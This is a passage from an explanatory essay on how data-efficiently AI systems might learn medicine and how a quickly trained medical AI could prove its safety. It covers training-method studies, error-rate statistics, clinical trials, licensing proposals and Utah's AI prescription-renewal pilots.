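Training several networks separately and averaging their predictions worked better, lowering the estimated limit to 3.27 with networks of only 300 million parameters each. Kim and colleagues estimate that, with unlimited computation, training with all their changes would need 5.17 times less data than the usual recipe. They also trained one small network to imitate eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit, so the finished model need not take much computation to run.

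Their most relevant result for a profession comes from training an already pretrained model further on mathematics. With the new methods, the model learned more from 4 billion tokens of mathematical text than from 73 billion with the usual settings, a reported 17.5-fold saving in data. A similar saving on medical cases would be very valuable, but patients vary more than mathematical text does, and nobody has shown that the result carries over to medicine.

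In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) used even less text, 100 million tokens, roughly half of what Patel thinks a person takes in by 18. They saved many versions of a network during training, taught later versions partly from earlier ones and combined their predictions. After 960 passes through the text, this method did as well as a standard recipe would with 12.9 times as much data. But 960 passes means processing 96 billion tokens, while the standard recipe would process about 1.3 billion once. For a network of the same size, that is roughly 74 times as much computation. With only 256 passes, the method already did as well as the standard recipe would with about 12 times as much data.

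A different training task can also look more efficient than it is. Diffusion language models learn to fill in missing tokens in any order, whereas ordinary models learn to predict the next one. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that diffusion models overtook ordinary ones when unique text was scarce and both were trained on it for many passes. But *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traced most of the advantage to randomly dropping tokens during training. Ordinary models did as well or better when trained with similar measures against memorising.

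*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) describes a way to get more from a collection of text by generating new documents. It works in three steps:

1. A program finds pairs of documents on closely related subjects, such as two case reports about the same disease.
2. A model learns to write the second document of each pair from the first.
3. That model writes new documents based on the whole collection, and the laboratory adds them to the training text.

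The method is based on the idea that ordinary training learns the patterns within each document but makes little direct use of the connections between documents. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, it achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much unique text would have given. Finding pairs of related documents, training a model to write new ones and generating them all take extra computation. The method also can't add facts about patients that the original documents didn't contain.

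In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained models on meaningless data, using moving patterns on a 12-by-12 grid in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. Each sequence followed a different random rule, which the model had to work out from what it had seen so far. After training on 164 million tokens of these patterns, models learned ordinary text 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. The benefit for reasoning was smaller. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share that a model solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

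A re-test has since cast doubt on these gains. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) first reproduced one of the improvements, a 5.4% reduction in perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token). They then changed the random starting values of the model's token representations, which improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the advantage of practising on patterns disappeared. With the same total computation, practising on patterns never beat training only on real text, even when the text had to be repeated. As an extra stage, the patterns helped models that had only 50 to 100 million tokens of text, but not those that had 1 billion tokens. The question isn't fully settled, because Stern and colleagues tested models with fewer than a billion parameters, while Lee and colleagues tested models with up to 3 billion.

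In the re-test, this gain nearly vanished when researchers changed one setting within the same kind of language model, so a method that works well in one laboratory's experiments may fail in a hospital for unexpected reasons. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* had used the original experiment as its example of saving both data and computation. Without that example, the evidence fits the post's main claim even better, because most of the other gains came from spending more computation on the same data.

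These savings of about 5 to 17 times are substantial but much smaller than the gap between models and people. Earlier estimates put a frontier model's text at 50,000 to 500,000 times a person's, and a 13-fold saving would reduce that to about 4,000 to 40,000 times. Researchers also can't simply multiply the savings together, because several of the methods work by preventing the same kind of memorising.

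But an AI system could learn quickly from recordings of people's work even if it needed more cases than people do. By the earlier estimate, recording 1,000 residents would be enough for a system that needs 100 times as many cases as a person. If today's systems need 1,000 times as many to learn a new medical skill, one more tenfold improvement would bring that down to 100 times.

### Forethought's forecast

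Forethought expects AI systems to find a more efficient learning method during a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research inside a data centre and make many years of progress in about one. By the end of that period, Forethought thinks, AI will probably learn real jobs from as little data as people do, or less. The improvement could come from better training from scratch, learning within a session, artificial training data or an entirely new approach. Forethought is unsure about training from scratch, because it isn't clear how much that method's data efficiency has improved so far. It is more hopeful about learning within a session, if models can keep a record of their internal "thoughts" instead of only words.

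It also concedes that the first AI systems to work as researchers will be bad at learning their own discoveries. They will match human researchers partly because they have read millions of posts and programs about current techniques, but no such material will exist for a technique they have just invented. Adding a few papers about it to the next model's training text won't help much, because that model will still need many examples. An AI system could therefore invent an excellent way to learn from few cases and then use it poorly.

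Forethought calls this the paradigm tax. AI companies could help models learn the new technique by generating large amounts of practice material about it or by improving how models learn within a session, but both would take time and computing power. Forethought also expects training data to become harder to improve once it is better than anything human experts can produce. It has not measured how much such problems would prolong the explosion, but would be surprised if they more than doubled its length.

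Forethought forecasts that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the end of the explosion. It assumes that the explosion produces an efficient learning method, that the method works outside the data centre and that companies share enough data about their work. Forethought also thinks that data shortages might significantly delay the point at which AI systems match human AI researchers, which has to come first. If the explosion never happens, the forecast gives no reason to expect AI to learn medicine within a year.

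## How a quickly trained system could prove its competence

If an AI system learned medicine in a few weeks, hospitals would still need evidence that it had. A residency builds the skill and provides the evidence at the same time, because supervisors watch residents treat patients for years as they improve. With a system that learned quickly, doctors might still be checking its work two years after its training ended.

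### How many cases a proof takes

Suppose a system treats n patients without a serious error. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a system handles n cases without an intervention, the 95% upper confidence limit on its intervention rate is about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. AMIE's study with real patients had 100 conversations without an intervention, so the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, a system needs about 30,000 cases without an intervention.

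A good system can easily fail this test. If its true rate of serious errors is 1 in 20,000 cases, half the allowed rate, it will make 1.5 such errors in 30,000 cases on average and has only a 22% chance of making none. With one error, it would need about 47,000 cases in total to prove the same thing, and with two, about 63,000.

No resident meets this standard either. Even 7,500 patient-days without a serious error would only show that a resident's rate of serious errors is below 1 in 2,500 patient-days. Hospitals accept less evidence from people partly because thousands of earlier doctors had the same training, while a new AI system has no such predecessors. The right threshold also depends on how often doctors make serious errors. If they made one in every 1,000 cases, about 3,000 cases without a serious error would be enough to show that the system was no worse.

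Copies can collect the cases in parallel. At ten patients a day, the time needed for 30,000 patients is:

| Copies | Working days | At 250 working days a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 12 years |
| 10 | 300 | 14 months |
| 100 | 30 | 6 weeks |
| 1,000 | 3 | Less than a week |

Identical copies of an AI system can share one record, which is an advantage over doctors, who each have to prove their own competence. But someone also has to notice the errors. If 1,000 copies handle 30,000 cases in three days and errors take six months to appear, the results won't be known until six months later. If a doctor spends five minutes checking each case, the checking takes 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person.

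### Other hospitals, patients and versions

The formula assumes independent cases, but patients at one hospital share its equipment, staff and way of writing notes. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ measures how much errors cluster within hospitals. With 30 hospitals, 1,000 patients at each and a ρ of just 0.01, the divisor is about 11. The 30,000 patients count as roughly 2,700, and a record with no errors shows only that the error rate is below about 1 in 900. Spreading the same patients over 300 hospitals would lower that limit to about 1 in 5,000.

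A good average can also hide a dangerous result for one group. If people over 80 make up 5% of patients, a trial has to include 600,000 patients to get 30,000 of them. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London told the Science Media Centre that good results on Boston cases reveal little about a 78-year-old with a head injury in a London emergency department. (He leads a project to build a British and European medical model, so he has an interest in saying so.)

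New versions are probably the hardest problem. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a month after GPT-5.4, so a company that waited six months for outcomes would be testing an outdated model. It could save some work by running the new version on stored cases and sending doctors only those where the decision had changed. If 2% of 30,000 decisions changed, doctors would review 600 cases. But this works badly for conversations, because the new version may ask a question whose answer isn't in the stored case.

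### Trials in ordinary care

The best-known study of a language model in everyday care comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes, but the clinician still makes the decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), which Penda wrote with OpenAI, compares 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others didn't. In a sample of visits rated by independent physicians, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. There was no significant difference between the two groups in how patients said they felt afterwards.

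The physicians judged the visits from the written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes. Penda had also learned from earlier versions of the tool not to tire clinicians with alerts, and it worked hard to get them to use it. Another company that installed the same model without this effort might get a worse result.

The Swedish mammography trial mentioned earlier has since followed its roughly 106,000 women for two years. Breast cancers diagnosed between screenings are ones that screening may have missed. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the group screened with AI and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the AI-supported method was no worse. The first women joined in 2021 and the result came out in 2026, so the proof took almost five years, and by then the software was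 at least that old.

Both studies tested clinicians working with AI. They are good evidence for using AI that way, but they can't show how often a system would harm patients if nobody checked its decisions.

### Licensing AI like a doctor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device. It has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow tasks (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025, *Software as a Medical Practitioner*). This approach suits a program that classifies lung lesions, but Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that it works much less well for a general model, particularly if one company built the model, a second adapted it and a third added plug-ins.

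Bressman and colleagues propose licensing such systems as clinicians instead. A licence would specify what the system may do. The system would have to reach minimum scores on those tasks, then complete supervised practice in an accredited clinic and be retested regularly, according to *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, a summary by CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for high-risk work, and the developer would be liable for low-risk work that the system did by itself, according to Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner*.

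Bergman, a researcher whom Penn LDI interviewed alongside Bressman, gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. An AI would first have to match the median human score on all three parts of the American licensing exam, then work under supervision as a resident does. Since models already do very well on written exams, and their scores predict little about how they do with patients, the supervised period would have to provide nearly all the evidence of the AI's competence.

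The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would turn a similar idea into law. It has three classes of licence and four levels of autonomy, and the state would have to decide within 90 days of a complete application. The board would need a two-thirds majority to restrict what AI may do. On a board of nine, four members could block a new restriction that the other five thought necessary for safety, which seems a poor rule for a technology whose errors may take months to appear.

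In their editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the licensing proposal "a clever thought experiment". They raise the difficulties of deciding who is responsible for the system and finding regulators who understand it. A licence also works partly by deterrence, because a doctor who loses it loses a career. An AI system has no career to lose, so the penalty has to fall on its developer. Because models can change from year to year, licensing them would also require a rule for how much a model can change before it needs a new licence.

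### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is already trying something close to this. In January 2026, the state and the company Doctronic launched a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions. State and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

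The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The system may renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. A renewal goes like this:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label.
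2. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose or schedule.
3. It asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, new illnesses and overdue blood tests.
4. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

The doctors' supervision shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of only 10% of cases, which would be much weaker.)

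If the system made no serious errors in 250 patients, its serious error rate would be below 1.2% by the 3/n rule. If it made none in all 1,250, the rate would be below about 0.25%. The later spot checks could easily miss a rare problem. If the system made 10,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 was dangerous, a 5% sample would contain no dangerous renewals in about 60% of months. Pharmacists and patients can also report problems, but they may not notice them.

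Most of the roughly 190 drugs on the original list are familiar medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. But the list also includes flecainide, one of the two drugs that increased deaths after heart attacks in the trial described earlier. Doctors still prescribe it for some patients with irregular heartbeats. Renewing it may be unsafe if the patient has developed heart disease since the first prescription, so even a routine renewal can require clinical judgement.

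In the first five months, Fierce Healthcare reports, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The system passed the other 28% of requests to a doctor. Reviewers agreed with 69% of these decisions and considered the rest too cautious. Out of every 100 requests, the system recommended about two renewals that neither doctor approved and held back about nine that it could have approved.

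The 97% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a second doctor looked only at the renewals that the first had questioned. The second opinion could therefore raise the system's score but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports a state spokesperson's earlier claim that the system matched doctors in more than 99% of cases. That claim is even weaker evidence about renewals, because the figure in the agreement is for treatment plans in 500 urgent-care visits. In those visits, the system and the clinician gave the same top diagnosis only 81% of the time.

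After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic also gave the office its own analyses of cases where the system and the doctors disagreed, and no case was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. According to slides from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, doctors agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. Matching that rate is a fair standard for judging a renewal, although two doctors can agree because both missed the same problem.

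The strongest criticism came from the state's own doctors. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined, noting that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects that a patient renewing a prescription may have overdue tests or new side effects, so renewals are more than paperwork. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement between the system and its reviewers doesn't by itself show that the system can safely work alone.

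These objections apply more to the later phases than to the first. They also need to be compared with current practice, because according to the agreement, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The state's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the system should have to see a patient's existing health record, and the state's slides list better access to records among the improvements to the pilot.

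Utah has since gone further. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began using AI to write first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10% each month. Nolla met the licensing board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two further pilots, which cover refills and pelvic floor therapy. Independent evaluators will assess the products, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

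### Training or only testing

Utah's slides use the phrase "digital residency" for one possible way to license AI. The schedule resembles a residency in that supervision shrinks as the system's record grows. Supervised practice also teaches a resident, who learns from each correction, but it only tests a system with fixed weights and no memory of earlier cases. Such a system will repeat a mistake until someone updates it.

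The people who work with a quickly trained system may learn more than the system does. In the Penda study, clinicians with the tool seem to have triggered fewer serious warnings over time, while the model behind the tool stayed the same.

Developers can use the pilot's results to improve the system, which makes the pilot part of its training. Doctronic's proposal mentions feeding clinical outcomes back into training, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. But that would change the same decisions that the doctors had been checking. The system held back 28 requests in 100, and reviewers thought it was right to hold back 19 of them. A small change meant to release the other nine could also release some of the 19, and the earlier clean record wouldn't reveal this.

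Further training can weaken the evidence that an AI system is competent, which is mostly not a problem with a resident. A hospital assumes that a doctor who learns from a mistake is at least as safe as before, but engineers know that a change to a model can damage something that used to work. Developers should probably freeze a version, test it under supervision, train the next version on what the doctors found, and then test again. Each round would have to last long enough for errors to appear, which might take a few months for prescription renewals and could take years for the care of chronic illness, but doctors would spend that time testing a skill the system already had.
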